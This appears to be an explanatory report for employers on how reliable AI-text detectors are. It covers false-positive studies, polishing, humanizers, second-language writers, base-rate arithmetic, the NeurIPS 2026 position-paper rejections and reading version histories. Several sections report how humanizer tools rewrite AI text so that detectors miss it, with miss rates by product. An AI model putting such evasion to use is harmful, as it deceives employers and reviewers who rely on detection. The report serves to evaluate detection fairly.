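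False positive rates also rose on passages of fewer than 50 words, to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero on restaurant reviews. GPTZero missed 44% of the short news passages written by Claude Opus 4 and Pangram missed 22%, though there seem to have been only nine of them. OriginalityAI rejected some of these passages as too short to score. Many workplace emails are this short. With tuned thresholds, neither Pangram nor GPTZero made any mistakes on résumés, the genre in the study closest to office writing, but the résumés averaged about 790 words.

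Saha and colleagues started with 3,499 peer reviews from scientific conferences held between 2013 and 2017, before reviewers could have used modern AI writing tools. They had AI models write new reviews of the same papers and polish the human ones. Pangram labeled none of the untouched human reviews "AI" or "mixed", while GPTZero labeled 1% of them "AI". Pangram caught 98.3% of the reviews that AI wrote without any human input, and GPTZero caught 95.8%.

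The open-source detectors did much worse. Fast-DetectGPT caught every such review by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but only about 70% of those by a more varied, mostly newer set of models. Binoculars hardly ever flagged a human text, but it caught only about 22% of the reviews by that second set of models.

Karr and colleagues used 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made three new versions of each: a rewording of the abstract alone, a rewording with the full article to consult, and a new abstract written from the article. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

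The table gives the results for Pangram first and GPTZero second. The ranges cover different AI models, genres or periods.

| | Jabarian and Imas | Saha and colleagues | Karr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided human text flagged | 0%; 0.7% | 0%; 1% | 0%; 0% |
| Fully AI text missed | 1.3–2.7%; 0.3–2.9% | 1.7%; 4.2% | 2.6–2.7%; 15–16% |
| Polished or reworded human text flagged | Not tested | 3.1%; 3.4% | 64–80%; 38–49% |
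| Humanized AI text missed | 0–5%; 26–77% | 55%; 13% | 97–99%; 96% |

The top two rows are fairly consistent and support the claim that good commercial detectors seldom flag prose that a person wrote unaided. The actual false positive rate may be somewhat higher than these tests show because, as Saha and colleagues point out, the old reviews were public and the detectors may have been trained on them. The same could be true of the novels and product reviews. Pangram's own estimate is about one false positive in 10,000 human texts.

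### Why the results on polished text differ so much

The third row matters most to employers. According to usage data that Saha and colleagues cite, nearly two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT are to modify the user's own text. Many organizations allow at least some of this use. Yet detectors flagged about 3% of such texts in one study and between 38% and 80% in the other.

The biggest difference is probably the instructions the researchers gave the AI models. Saha and colleagues told the models to improve grammar, flow and clarity while keeping the structure, meaning and technical content, and they discarded any result more than a quarter longer than the original. Karr and colleagues told their model to rewrite the abstract to sound better and more human-like, and to make at least some changes. They call the result light editing, and in places editing that guidelines would allow, but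 acknowledge that it was closer to light generative rewriting than to grammar correction. They didn't check whether the rewrites preserved the meaning. An employer with a strict polishing-only rule might therefore count these flags as correct.

Saha and colleagues also tested how much the prompt matters. Models sometimes added new material when the prompt included the paper under review, left out the instruction to preserve the content, or set a word limit longer than the draft. With these prompts, Pangram labeled around 20% of the polished reviews "AI", compared with about 3% under the stricter prompts. In one example, a model asked to polish a review added points the reviewer had never made. An employee could likewise hand in claims she never wrote without noticing, and sincerely say she had only polished the text.

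The studies also counted flags differently. Saha and colleagues counted only the label "AI" and treated "mixed" as acceptable, while Karr and colleagues ignored the labels and counted every score of 0.5 or more. If Saha and colleagues had also counted "mixed", the share of polished reviews flagged would have risen from 3.1% to 25.3% for Pangram and from 3.4% to 89.5% for GPTZero. Pangram labelled three-quarters of the polished reviews "human", so it would miss most polishing under a complete ban on AI. GPTZero would catch most of it, since it labelled most of the reviews "mixed".

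Genre and length may account for some of the rest. The abstracts and their rewrites averaged about 180 words, compared with about 350 for the peer reviews, so detectors had less text to analyze. Published abstracts are also dense and formal, so a model's rewording may affect more of the text. This is a guess, because neither study compared genres under the same prompt.

Error rates also depend on which AI model polished the text. Pangram labeled 0.5% of the reviews "AI" when GPT-5 had polished them, compared with 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.5% for Qwen. GPTZero's rates ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5 to 9.2% for Qwen. Two colleagues who follow the same rule and give the same instruction to different chatbots could face a tenfold difference in the risk of a false flag. Karr and colleagues used only Gemini 3 Flash, and another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was among the worst for Pangram in the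 other study.

Detectors are less likely to flag text that has had only mild help from software. Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion that the writing assistant Grammarly made on 100 human reviews, and Pangram labeled 89 of the results "human", 11 "mixed" and none "AI". Translation was riskier. When they translated reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back into English, Pangram labeled at least about 1% of them "AI" in every combination of language and translation service. When they added personal style instructions to the polishing prompt, such as a request for short sentences, the rate of "AI" labels was still 2.4%.

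Even editing by people can change a detector's score. Park and colleagues compared documents before and after a company's human editors corrected them. For the 2018 to 2022 documents, editing cut the false positive rate of one open classifier, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. Heavier editing was associated with larger shifts. One of the researchers works for the company. The team tested no commercial detectors, so the figures don't show how Pangram or GPTZero would perform. The results suggest that some open detectors respond to polishing itself, whether a person or an AI does it.

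An employer that allows polishing can't know from these studies whether its own false positive rate would be nearer 3% or 60%. It could estimate the rate by having its approved chatbot polish reports that staff wrote before late 2022, with instructions its policy allows, and counting how many the detector flags.

### What humanizers do to the results

A humanizer is a tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human. Here the three studies disagree even more.

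Jabarian and Imas put all their AI passages through one commercial humanizer. Pangram still missed at most 5% of them in any genre, and none of the novel excerpts or résumés. OriginalityAI missed up to 21%, and GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%, depending on the genre and the model.

Saha and colleagues used a different commercial humanizer on fully AI-written peer reviews. The share that Pangram labeled "AI" fell from 100% to 44.6%, but Pangram labeled another 48.2% "mixed". An employer that banned AI completely would therefore still have seen 92.8% of the reviews flagged, while one that acted only on the "AI" label would have missed more than half. GPTZero detected 86.7%, a better result than in the earlier study. The three open-source detectors detected none of the reviews.

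Karr and colleagues used the same company's humanizer as Saha and colleagues, and Pangram missed 97% to 99% of the humanized texts while GPTZero missed 96%. The two detectors' results agreed moderately often before humanizing but only weakly afterward, so an employer gains little by buying both and checking whether they agree.

Several things could explain the gap. The humanizer's settings or version may have changed, the abstracts were shorter than the reviews, and Karr and colleagues counted scores instead of labels. Many of their humanized texts were also rewordings of human abstracts, which are harder to catch than text that AI wrote from scratch. Detectors and humanizers both change often, so results may not hold from one month to the next. Since the newest of the three studies has the worst results, an employer should not take a "human" verdict as evidence that no AI was involved.

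Humanizing can also damage a text by adding claims that were not in the AI version. In the examples that Jabarian and Imas print, a two-sentence AI passage about respectful language gained a recommendation from a "Council of Mayo Clinic", and an AI news story about a failed bill gained a court defeat. These are only two examples, and Karr and colleagues did not check whether their humanized abstracts kept their meaning. Still, a manager who checks the facts in a report may find signs of AI use that a detector misses.

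Humanizers can backfire on honest writers too. Saha and colleagues considered the case of a reviewer who polishes her own draft with AI, as the rules allow, and then humanizes it to be safe. GPTZero labeled 65.6% of such reviews "AI", up from 3% before humanizing. Pangram's rate rose only from 3% to 3.6%.

Karr and colleagues describe a policy trap in which people who reword their own text with AI are more likely to be flagged than people who generate a text with AI and then disguise it. In their data, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the reworded abstracts and under 4% of the disguised ones. But they warn against treating the two figures as the same kind of error, since some rules also forbid rewording with AI.

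### Uneven errors by field

Karr and colleagues found that how often detectors flagged the abstracts from 2023 to 2025 varied widely by academic subject. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the untouched abstracts in chemistry, 9.6% in computer science, 24.1% in political science and 26.6% in theology. GPTZero's figures were lower but followed much the same order, from 1.1% in chemistry to 15.2% in both political science and theology.

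These may not be errors. Nobody knows which of those authors had used AI, and theologians may have used it more, or in more visible ways. Neither detector flagged any abstract from 2013 to 2015 in any field, which suggests that theological prose doesn't naturally look like AI output. But the study can't rule out that people's own writing has changed since 2022 from reading so much AI prose.

The researchers also found that scores rose with the share of long words and academic vocabulary and fell with the share of numbers and symbols. The calculation combined the original abstracts with the AI rewrites, which may contain more long words, so it doesn't show that a person who likes long words is at greater risk.

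The same rewording seems to produce different results in different fields. Pangram flagged 92.4% of the reworded theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and 69.9% of those in computer science. A company's policy staff and engineers might use the same chatbot in the same way and be flagged at different rates, so comparing departments by their flag rates would be unsafe.

### Writers with English as a second language

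The best-known criticism of detectors dates from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency test. The detectors wrongly classified more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated but made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders. They misclassified the TOEFL essays because the writing was predictable. Writers with a limited vocabulary choose common words, which lowers perplexity, and the essays that all seven detectors got wrong had especially low perplexity. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) also presents these results.

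Liang and colleagues tested the explanation by having ChatGPT change the essays' vocabulary. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their word choice, and more of the American essays after it simplified theirs. With those detectors, using AI could therefore make a human-written essay less likely to be flagged.

Newer evidence is more reassuring, though incomplete. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection, responded that its detector showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only on texts under 300 words, below the length it recommends. This is a company's account of its own product, but it fits the general finding that detectors make more errors on short texts.

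In an independent study, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy from 2020 to 2025, each with at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. ChatGPT appeared a day before the 2022 deadline, so they treated every flag from 2020 to 2022 as false. Pangram labeled no more than 0.1% of essays from those years "AI", and GPTZero gave its strictest verdict, "AI" with high confidence, to between 0.1% and 0.3%. The researchers found no sign that the false positive rate was higher for international applicants or those who had taken an English test.

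That finding has limits. Under its strict verdict, GPTZero flagged about 0.8% of the early applicants, or roughly thirty people, so a moderate gap between groups could have gone unnoticed. People applying to a competitive graduate program also probably write better English than many TOEFL candidates and some employees who write competently in a second language at work.

Park and colleagues studied a wider range of non-native writing, including admissions essays and some business documents. Four of their 13 open detectors flagged less than 1% of the originals, but the rest flagged between 17% and 100%. These figures don't prove bias, because the study had no native speakers for comparison, and one of the worst detectors is from the same GPT-2 generation as the one that flagged 95% of the human passages in Jabarian and Imas's test. But a second-language writer's risk of being wrongly flagged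 does depend on which detector the employer chooses.

There is less evidence about other groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* reports anecdotes of both people and detectors mistaking autistic people's writing for AI.

The admissions study also shows that the chance of a false flag grows with the number of documents a person submits, even when the error rate per document is small. If a detector wrongly flags a share *p* of human texts and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* texts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Pangram labeled 2.8% of the 2022 essays "AI" or "mixed". For five essays the formula gives a 13% chance, and 11.9% of applicants had at least one such flag. An employee who files fifty reports a year has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag that year, even if *p* is only 0.1%.

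Formatting also caused errors. Before testing, Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay questions and formatting marks from the files. This changed the label on 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to not AI. Company documents are full of templates, standard clauses and headings that the named author didn't write, so an employer should remove these before scoring the documents.

For second-language writers, the larger risk today may come from polishing their work with AI. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. The program banned AI, so most flags were probably correct. In a company that allows polishing, staff who work in a second language have the most reason to use it, and most false flags occur on polished text. Even a detector that treats everyone's unaided writing equally could therefore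 wrongly flag these employees more often than their colleagues.

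## Screening documents with a detector: thresholds, base rates and the NeurIPS 2026 case

An employer that runs every report through a detector will get some false flags. The number depends on the detector, but just as much on what kinds of documents staff write, how much permitted polishing they do and how many of them break the rule. The employer can measure some of these factors before questioning anyone.

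### Testing on documents from before 2022

The best material for testing a detector is what the organization's own staff wrote before 2022, because nearly every flag on it will be a false positive. Isley and colleagues used admissions essays from 2020 to 2022 in the same way. The sample should contain the kinds of document the employer plans to screen, because a detector that makes no mistakes on tender documents may still make them on incident reports.

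The sample also has to be larger than most people expect. If a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of human documents, the chance that it flags none of *n* documents is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If *f* is 0.5%, that chance drops to 5% at about 600 documents. An employer that tests 600 old documents and sees no flags can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.5%. If it tested only 100 and saw no flags, it could say only that the rate is probably below 3%.

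Setting a threshold takes more documents than checking one. *IdeaLens* (2026), a detector for AI-generated ideas, used 80,000 human documents in eight formats and set a threshold only where at least 25 false positives were expected. By that standard, an employer aiming for a 0.5% false positive rate needs 5,000 old documents, or 5,000 of each kind for separate thresholds. Few companies have that many. A smaller one can pool its documents under a single threshold, but the average can then hide a high error rate on one kind of document.

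The employer should hold back some old documents and check the threshold on those. In *NormDetect* (2026), the open detector Fast-DetectGPT flagged 21 of 7,521 human-written documents in a separate test set, 2.8 times the rate it had been calibrated for. If an employer's threshold were off by the same factor, an intended false positive rate of 0.5% would be 1.4%.

The employer also needs AI-polished copies of the same documents, since the originals show nothing about how the detector treats permitted polishing.

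### Fixing a ceiling on false positives

Next the employer decides what false positive rate it will tolerate, which Jabarian and Imas call a policy cap. If the cap is 0.5%, for example, the employer raises the detector's threshold until no more than 0.5% of its own human-written documents score above it.

It makes sense to start from a cap on false positives because the same score means different things in different products. In Jabarian and Imas's test, GPTZero flagged 0.7% of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so an employer that raised its threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 would have flagged just as many. Over the same range, Pangram's rate fell from 0.1% to zero. When every product has to meet the same cap, the employer can compare how much AI text each one misses. Pangram was the only one to meet a cap of 0.5% without missing much more AI text. GPTZero and OriginalityAI did much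 better under a cap of 1%.

Jabarian and Imas also tried capping false flags at 0.01%, and Pangram still missed only about 1% of the passages from most AI models. But their test had 1,992 human passages, and 0.01% of that is a fifth of a passage, so meeting the cap meant flagging none of them. The result is weak evidence of how many false flags Pangram would raise over 10,000 documents.

A cap on the false positive rate is easier to choose when it is expressed as a number of wrongful accusations. Saha and colleagues do this for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, which collected more than 75,000 peer reviews. A rate of 0.1% would have produced 75 wrongful accusations, and 3% would have produced 2,250.

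A strict cap on false positives may not protect staff who polish with AI. Jabarian and Imas suggest that it would let light help such as Grammarly's through but miss more AI text. That may be right for Grammarly, but Karr and colleagues found no threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 that kept flags on original abstracts, flags on reworded abstracts and missed AI text all low. Between 0.4 and 0.6, Pangram still flagged about 80% of the human abstracts that AI had reworded. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 mainly increased the share of AI rewrites it missed, from 10.5% to 13.5%. Moving the threshold cannot separate permitted from forbidden texts when both score near the top of the scale.

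### Retesting when new AI models appear

The cap limits false flags, but not the AI text that a detector starts to miss when staff switch to a new model.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 versions of AI models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts that a scientific journal had published before ChatGPT. They trained their own detectors and set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained and tested on rewrites by the same version caught a median of 99.9%. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions still caught more than 85% of the rewrites from 18 of 20 versions, but only 26.6% of GPT-5's and 3.8% of those from Muse-Glimmer, a 2026 Meta model. These two models' vocabulary also differed most from that of their predecessors.

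An employer that tracked only its false positive rate would not notice such a failure, because new AI models do not change how the detector scores old human documents.

Adding detectors raises the false-flag rate unless their thresholds are set together. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, one for each model version, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. Each detector alone wrongly flagged about 1% of human abstracts, but together they flagged 11.9%. A single detector trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged 0.8% and missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Setting the thresholds for all 23 detectors together lowered their false-flag rate to about the same level, and they missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. An employer that buys two detectors and acts when either one flags a document should therefore set their thresholds as a pair.

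Pangram showed the same pattern, wrongly flagging one of 5,000 human abstracts and missing most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno recommend retesting a detector whenever a new model is released, and testing it on older models too, since detectors trained on the newest versions could miss text from the oldest. An employer that supplies its staff with a chatbot knows which model to test, but not what they use on their own accounts.

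### How many flags will be right

Suppose a company allows AI polishing and screens 2,000 documents a year. Forty of them (2%) break its rule on AI use, and AI has polished half of the other 1,960. The detector catches 95% of the documents that break the rule. It wrongly flags 0.5% of the unpolished documents and 3.1% of the polished ones, the rate at which Pangram labeled polished peer reviews "AI" in Saha and colleagues' main test. The table also shows the results if 20% of documents break the rule.

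| | 2% break the rule | 20% break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that break the rule | 40 | 400 |
| Right flags | 38 | 380 |
| Wrong flags on plain documents | 4.9 of 980 | 4 of 800 |
| Wrong flags on polished documents | 30.4 of 980 | 24.8 of 800 |
| Share of flags that are right | 52% | 93% |

With 2% rule-breaking, the company gets 38 correct flags and about 35 wrong ones, so a manager who takes a flag as proof will be wrong nearly half the time. About 30 of the 35 wrong flags fall on people who polished their work in ways the rules allow. With 20% rule-breaking, 93% of the same detector's flags are correct.

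In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of rule-breaking documents the detector catches and *f* its average false positive rate on permitted documents (1.8% here), then:

share of flags that are right = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives a starker example, in which a detector catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 100 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 95 of them correctly and 495 human essays wrongly, so only 16% of its flags are correct. If half the essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are correct. For the same reason, a score of "98% AI-generated" doesn't mean a 98% chance that AI wrote the text. Reading it that way requires knowing how common AI text was in the collection the detector's maker calibrated it on, and whether it is equally common in the documents being checked.

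The result depends heavily on the 3.1%. Saha and colleagues found that text polished with GPT-5 was labelled "AI" only 0.5% of the time. If everyone polished with GPT-5, the company would get about 10 wrong flags, and four out of five flags would be right. If staff used the looser prompts that pushed the rate to around 20%, there would be about 200 wrong flags, and only 16% of flags would be right. At the 80% rate that Karr and colleagues measured, fewer than one flag in twenty would be right, though a strict employer might count many of those rewordings as breaches.

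The base rate is harder to find out, because the people who know it have reasons not to tell. An employer can estimate it from the share of documents the detector flags, *r*:

*b* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

In the example, the detector flags 73 of 2,000 documents, or 3.7%, and the formula correctly returns 2%. But if the true false positive rate were 3.7% instead of 1.8%, 2,000 honest documents would produce about as many flags. When rule-breaking is rare, a small error in *f* can therefore make the estimate badly wrong.

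The estimate is much safer when rule-breaking is common. Isley and colleagues found that in 2025, 56% of applicants to the master's program had submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified, with high confidence, as AI-written, although the applicants had signed a statement that they had not used generative AI. GPTZero's false positives on the older essays were far too rare to explain that figure. A company therefore can't assume its base rate is low just because all its staff sign a declaration. It could run the detector over a batch of documents with the names removed and count how many it flags before deciding whether to screen individuals.

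Scanning would cost the company about $45 a year at the average Pangram fee in Jabarian and Imas's study. Nearly all the expense would come from investigating the 73 flags properly.

### The risk to someone who writes a lot

If a detector's false positive rate is 0.5%, an employee who files 200 documents a year and never uses AI has a 63% chance of at least one false flag that year (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If she polishes every document and the rate is 3.1%, a false flag is almost certain.

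These figures assume that errors are independent, meaning that a false flag on one document doesn't make a false flag on the same writer's next document more likely. That is doubtful, because detectors respond to style, and a person's style carries over between documents. An average rate of 0.5% could come from a detector that wrongly flags a quarter of the documents written by 2% of writers and none written by anyone else. One of those writers, producing 200 documents a year, would get about fifty false flags. Her manager would probably see those flags as overwhelming evidence, although they would all have the same cause. In the admissions study, false flags fell on slightly fewer applicants than independent errors would predict, but the gap was small enough that it could be chance.

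An employer can easily check for this by running the detector over work the same person wrote before 2022. If the detector flags that work too, its flags on their newer work are weak evidence that they used AI.

### NeurIPS 2026: the rule and the scan

In 2026 NeurIPS publicly went through much of this procedure for its position-paper track, which is for papers that argue for a viewpoint instead of reporting new results. Several hundred authors' papers were at stake. The call for papers let authors use AI in the research behind the paper, but limited its use in the final text to copy-editing and similar small changes. On submission, authors had to declare their AI use and attest that they had followed the rule. Breaches could lead to desk rejection, which means rejection without peer review.

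After the deadline in May, NeurIPS ran the submissions through the detector Pangram, which split each paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flagged those with a probability above 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that were flagged. Of 969 papers, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%. NeurIPS cautioned that this score means AI had a substantive part in many passages, not that it wrote the whole paper.

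The position-paper track began in 2025, so the organizers had no older submissions to test on. They used papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers. None of the 159 FAccT papers from 2022 scored 50% or higher. Of the 204 from 2025, 1% scored 50% or higher and none scored 100%. In the position-paper track, 8.2% of the 2025 submissions scored 100%, and that share more than tripled in 2026.

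The organizers then considered an objection to their result, that the detector might flag a 300-word window because of a few AI sentences that the rule allowed. They reran the detector with windows of about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to 2.2%. The share scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

Smaller windows also made the detector miss more AI-written text. The organizers tested it on ten papers written by ChatGPT, all of which scored 100% with the default windows. With 100-word windows, three of the ten fell below 90%, and with 50-word windows all of them did. NeurIPS chose 100-word windows, which let some AI-written papers through but gave firmer evidence against the rest.

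Finally, they tested which kinds of AI assistance the detector flags. They took one 100-word passage from each of ten 2022 FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 work on it in 12 ways, from proofreading to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged none of the permissible uses but flagged the clearly impermissible ones. When the model completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged it if AI had written 20% or less of the text.

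This was a small test. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged a quarter of properly copy-edited passages, it would have a better than one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of ten. The test also used a single OpenAI model, and Pangram had rarely flagged text polished by OpenAI's GPT-5 in Saha and colleagues' study, so the organizers may have tested close to the most favorable case for Pangram.

### NeurIPS 2026: the decisions and the appeals

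On 2 June 2026 NeurIPS announced the outcome. It had combined the Pangram scores with the authors' declarations and their other submissions.

| Pangram score | Other evidence | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | 77 | Rejected without appeal |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one scoring this high, or had another paper desk-rejected | 79 | Rejected without appeal |
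| 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected without appeal |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Asked for evidence |

NeurIPS therefore rejected 178 papers outright, 18.4% of the total, and gave the authors of another 123 until 15 June to defend them.

Those 123 authors had to link to an online copy of the paper with its version history and mark a version from before they used AI, the version just after the heaviest AI edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its work afterward. NeurIPS said it might consider well-motivated equivalents.

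Both kinds of supporting evidence have a weakness. An author's other high-scoring papers corroborate a flag only if the detector's errors are independent. An author whose natural style triggers false flags would trigger them on every paper, and would look guiltier for having submitted two. The declaration is better evidence, because a high score contradicts a statement that the authors used no AI. But it left wrongly flagged authors worse off for telling the truth, since authors who declared no AI use faced rejection at a score of 50%, while those who admitted using AI were normally safe below 80%.

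NeurIPS does not appear to have published the outcome of the appeals, although final decisions were due on 24 September. Nobody outside the conference seems to know how many of the 123 authors sent a version history or how many papers survived. Outsiders probably can't work it out either. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) found that the previous year's desk-rejected papers were not public on OpenReview, the submission site. The missing information is a loss, because the 123 files would be the best available evidence of how often a detector gives a high score to somebody who kept the rule. The 178 papers rejected without appeal produced no such evidence. In 2025 NeurIPS reviewed each desk-rejected position paper in two independent passes and was considering a public appeals process.

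### Who should bear the burden of proof

The track chairs defended their decision mainly by arguing that anyone can quickly generate a fluent paper, submit it and leave reviewers to check it. Authors who use AI heavily but responsibly often look the same as authors who don't check its work. The chairs thought it wrong to make the whole research community tell these groups apart, so they held that authors who rely on AI should document their process and produce the record if asked.

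Reviewers' time is scarce. According to NeurIPS (2026), about 35% of the track's reviewers were unresponsive in 2025. Some reviewers make a similar argument in the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, a pledge to decline papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. But the pledge doesn't endorse accepting or rejecting papers on evidence of AI text alone, and it says longer-term solutions should not depend heavily on detection.

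The case against the decision is that a detector's score can fairly shift the burden of proof to an author only if it is reliable for that kind of paper, that kind of AI help and the models authors now use. Nakajima and Mizuno, who discuss the NeurIPS rejections, conclude that a detector's benchmark accuracy is provisional. Saha and colleagues go further and say that detectors cannot enforce a polishing-only rule on peer reviews.

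The evidence suggests that NeurIPS wrongly flagged few papers written without AI. It found no false positives among 159 old FAccT papers, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1.9%. Even at that rate, about 18 of the 969 submissions would have been false alarms, while NeurIPS acted on 301. The test on old papers used Pangram's default windows, and NeurIPS reported no control of that size for the 100-word windows it used to make decisions. But Nakajima and Mizuno found only one false flag in 5,000 with the same version of Pangram that NeurIPS used.

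Polished papers are harder to judge. Saha and colleagues warn against applying their 3.1% rate to the NeurIPS papers, because it is closer to a rate per window than per paper. A 5,000-word paper has about 50 windows of 100 words. If Pangram wrongly flagged 3.1% of polished windows independently, it would flag one or two on average, and the chance of reaching 25 would be almost zero. Even at 20% per window, the chance would be about two in a million. But Saha and colleagues note that one author's style may cause the same error in many windows, and they can't tell from their data whether it does.

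The calculation changes if an author had AI reword every paragraph as thoroughly as Karr and colleagues did. Pangram flagged about 80% of their reworded texts, so such a paper could score around 80% or higher. It is unclear whether its author broke the rule, since NeurIPS classed heavy line editing as "borderline permissible". Someone could therefore have lost a paper, without appeal, for help that the organizers had not clearly forbidden. A clearer rule might have prevented this, though a better detector would not have.

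The extra work is a good reason for the chairs to ask authors for records, but a poor reason to refuse to look at records that authors already have. Hearing the other 178 would have raised the number of possible appeals from 123 to 301, which is a lot of work, but that group included the people with the most to lose. The call for papers asked for a statement about AI use and did not mention version histories, so an author who wrote offline and saved over old drafts learned only in June that she needed them. The required evidence also assumed that authors had used AI, and an author who had used none would have had no version from before the AI edits to mark. ICML was more cautious that year with reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. Its *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that it used no generic AI-text detectors and had a person verify every flag.

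An employer could avoid the notice problem by telling staff in advance which drafts to keep. It would have less excuse than NeurIPS for making writers prove the work is their own, because it usually has the drafts and logs on its own systems and can check them before accusing anyone.

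## Version histories and records of typing

An employer's systems often hold a record of how staff wrote a document, but the level of detail depends on the program. Google Docs keeps almost every change a writer makes, while Microsoft Word keeps, at best, a series of saved copies. Neither records how a writer composed text somewhere else.

### What Google Docs and Word keep

Google Docs stores a document as a list of small changes. Each change inserts or deletes characters at a certain position, and Google records the time and the user's identity with each one. As Somers explains in *How I Reverse Engineered Google Docs* (2014), Google probably chose this design so that several people could type in one document at once. It also lets a program rebuild the document as it stood at any moment. Somers recovered 39,154 revisions of an article he had begun almost four years earlier.

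The version history menu in Google Docs shows only a small part of a document's editing record. Somers estimated that it offers at most a hundred versions of a document that has been edited tens of thousands of times. Google's *Find what's changed in a file* says that Docs may merge revisions, and suggests naming important versions, up to 40 per document, to prevent this. An examiner who wants the full detail needs a replay tool such as Draftback, a browser extension Somers wrote. According to the Chrome Web Store's *Draftback* page, it has more than 500,000 users, mostly teachers looking for plagiarism and ChatGPT use, and it works on documents written before it was installed.

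Anyone who can edit a document can see its history, but people who can only read it cannot. Somers found that people were surprised, and a little unnerved, to learn that sharing a document also shares a record of them typing it. On some business plans, an editor can also select a passage and see who changed it, which helps when a report has several authors.

The owner of a document can permanently delete all unnamed versions, or only those up to a version she picks. Neither option deletes named versions. Copying the file has a similar effect because the copy starts a new history, according to an answer in *Delete revision history* (2019), a thread on Google's help forum. A report with a very short history may therefore be a clean copy that its author made before sharing it, perhaps to hide a clumsy first draft.

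An IT department can also miss part of a document's history if it downloads the revisions with a program. Google's *Method*, a page for software developers, warns that the downloaded list may omit the oldest revisions and that the editor's own menu may be more complete. An investigator who relied on the download could wrongly conclude that a document began half-written. For files that people only upload to Google Drive, such as PDFs, Google's *Manage file revisions* says that old versions are typically kept for 30 days, or less if a file accumulates 100 of them.

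Word keeps a version history only for files stored in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's online storage services, and not for files saved only on a laptop's hard drive, according to Microsoft's *View previous versions of Office files*. Users with personal accounts can retrieve the last 25 versions. On work accounts, the number depends on each SharePoint library's settings. The default is 500 versions per file, according to a post on Microsoft Tech Community, and since late 2024 administrators have been able to set SharePoint to delete older versions automatically.

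Each Word version is a copy of the whole file, so an examiner has to compare one copy with the next. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros (2025) describes a book manuscript that accumulated 519 versions in about nine months, roughly two a day. With gaps that long, an examiner could see that a section appeared on Tuesday but not whether it took four hours or one second. The same article explains that when an organization sets a retention rule, SharePoint must keep every version so that lawyers can search them. An employer that expects disputes about authorship could set such a rule in advance.

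Neither program can record drafting done elsewhere. A paragraph that someone wrote in an email to herself, on paper or in a notes app reaches the document in one piece, as a paragraph from a chatbot would.

### Reading one history

In this invented example, the analyst who reports on late deliveries may use AI only to polish her writing, and a colleague doubts that she wrote her latest report. A manager replays the report's version history in Google Docs and compares it with the company's other records.

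| Time | Change in the document | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:40 | 310 words appear at once | Her email has the same words, as notes on Friday's call with the haulier |
| Monday 9:55 to 11:30 | She types 420 words of findings and deletes 150 of them | She ran the database query at 9:50 |
| Tuesday 14:05 | 380 words appear at once, a finished section on causes | No match in her email or files |
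| Tuesday 14:10 to 14:15 | She changes 12 words in that section | None |
| Wednesday 16:00 to 16:50 | She rewrites the conclusion, then types the introduction | At 15:00 a meeting rejected her first recommendation |

The manager would first look at how the document grew. Its length jumps twice, but a jump alone means little. When Somers graphed the history of one of his own articles, the document got long very quickly because he began with many thousands of words of notes. He then went through it three times, slowly near the top at first and then faster and further down. The analyst's paste on Monday looks much the same, and her email explains where the words came from.

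We can learn more about Tuesday's paste from how she revised it. Writers usually break up their notes as they use them, but the section on causes was already finished when she pasted it and hardly changed afterward. The rest of the report looks like ordinary composition, since she deleted over a third of the findings she typed and wrote the introduction last. Someone copying out a finished text would more likely type it from start to finish.

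The best support for her account comes from records outside the document. The findings appeared in the document just after she ran the query, and the conclusion changed an hour after a meeting that gave her a reason to change it. Anyone can type slowly to make a version history look natural, but making it match a calendar and a database that other people control is much harder.

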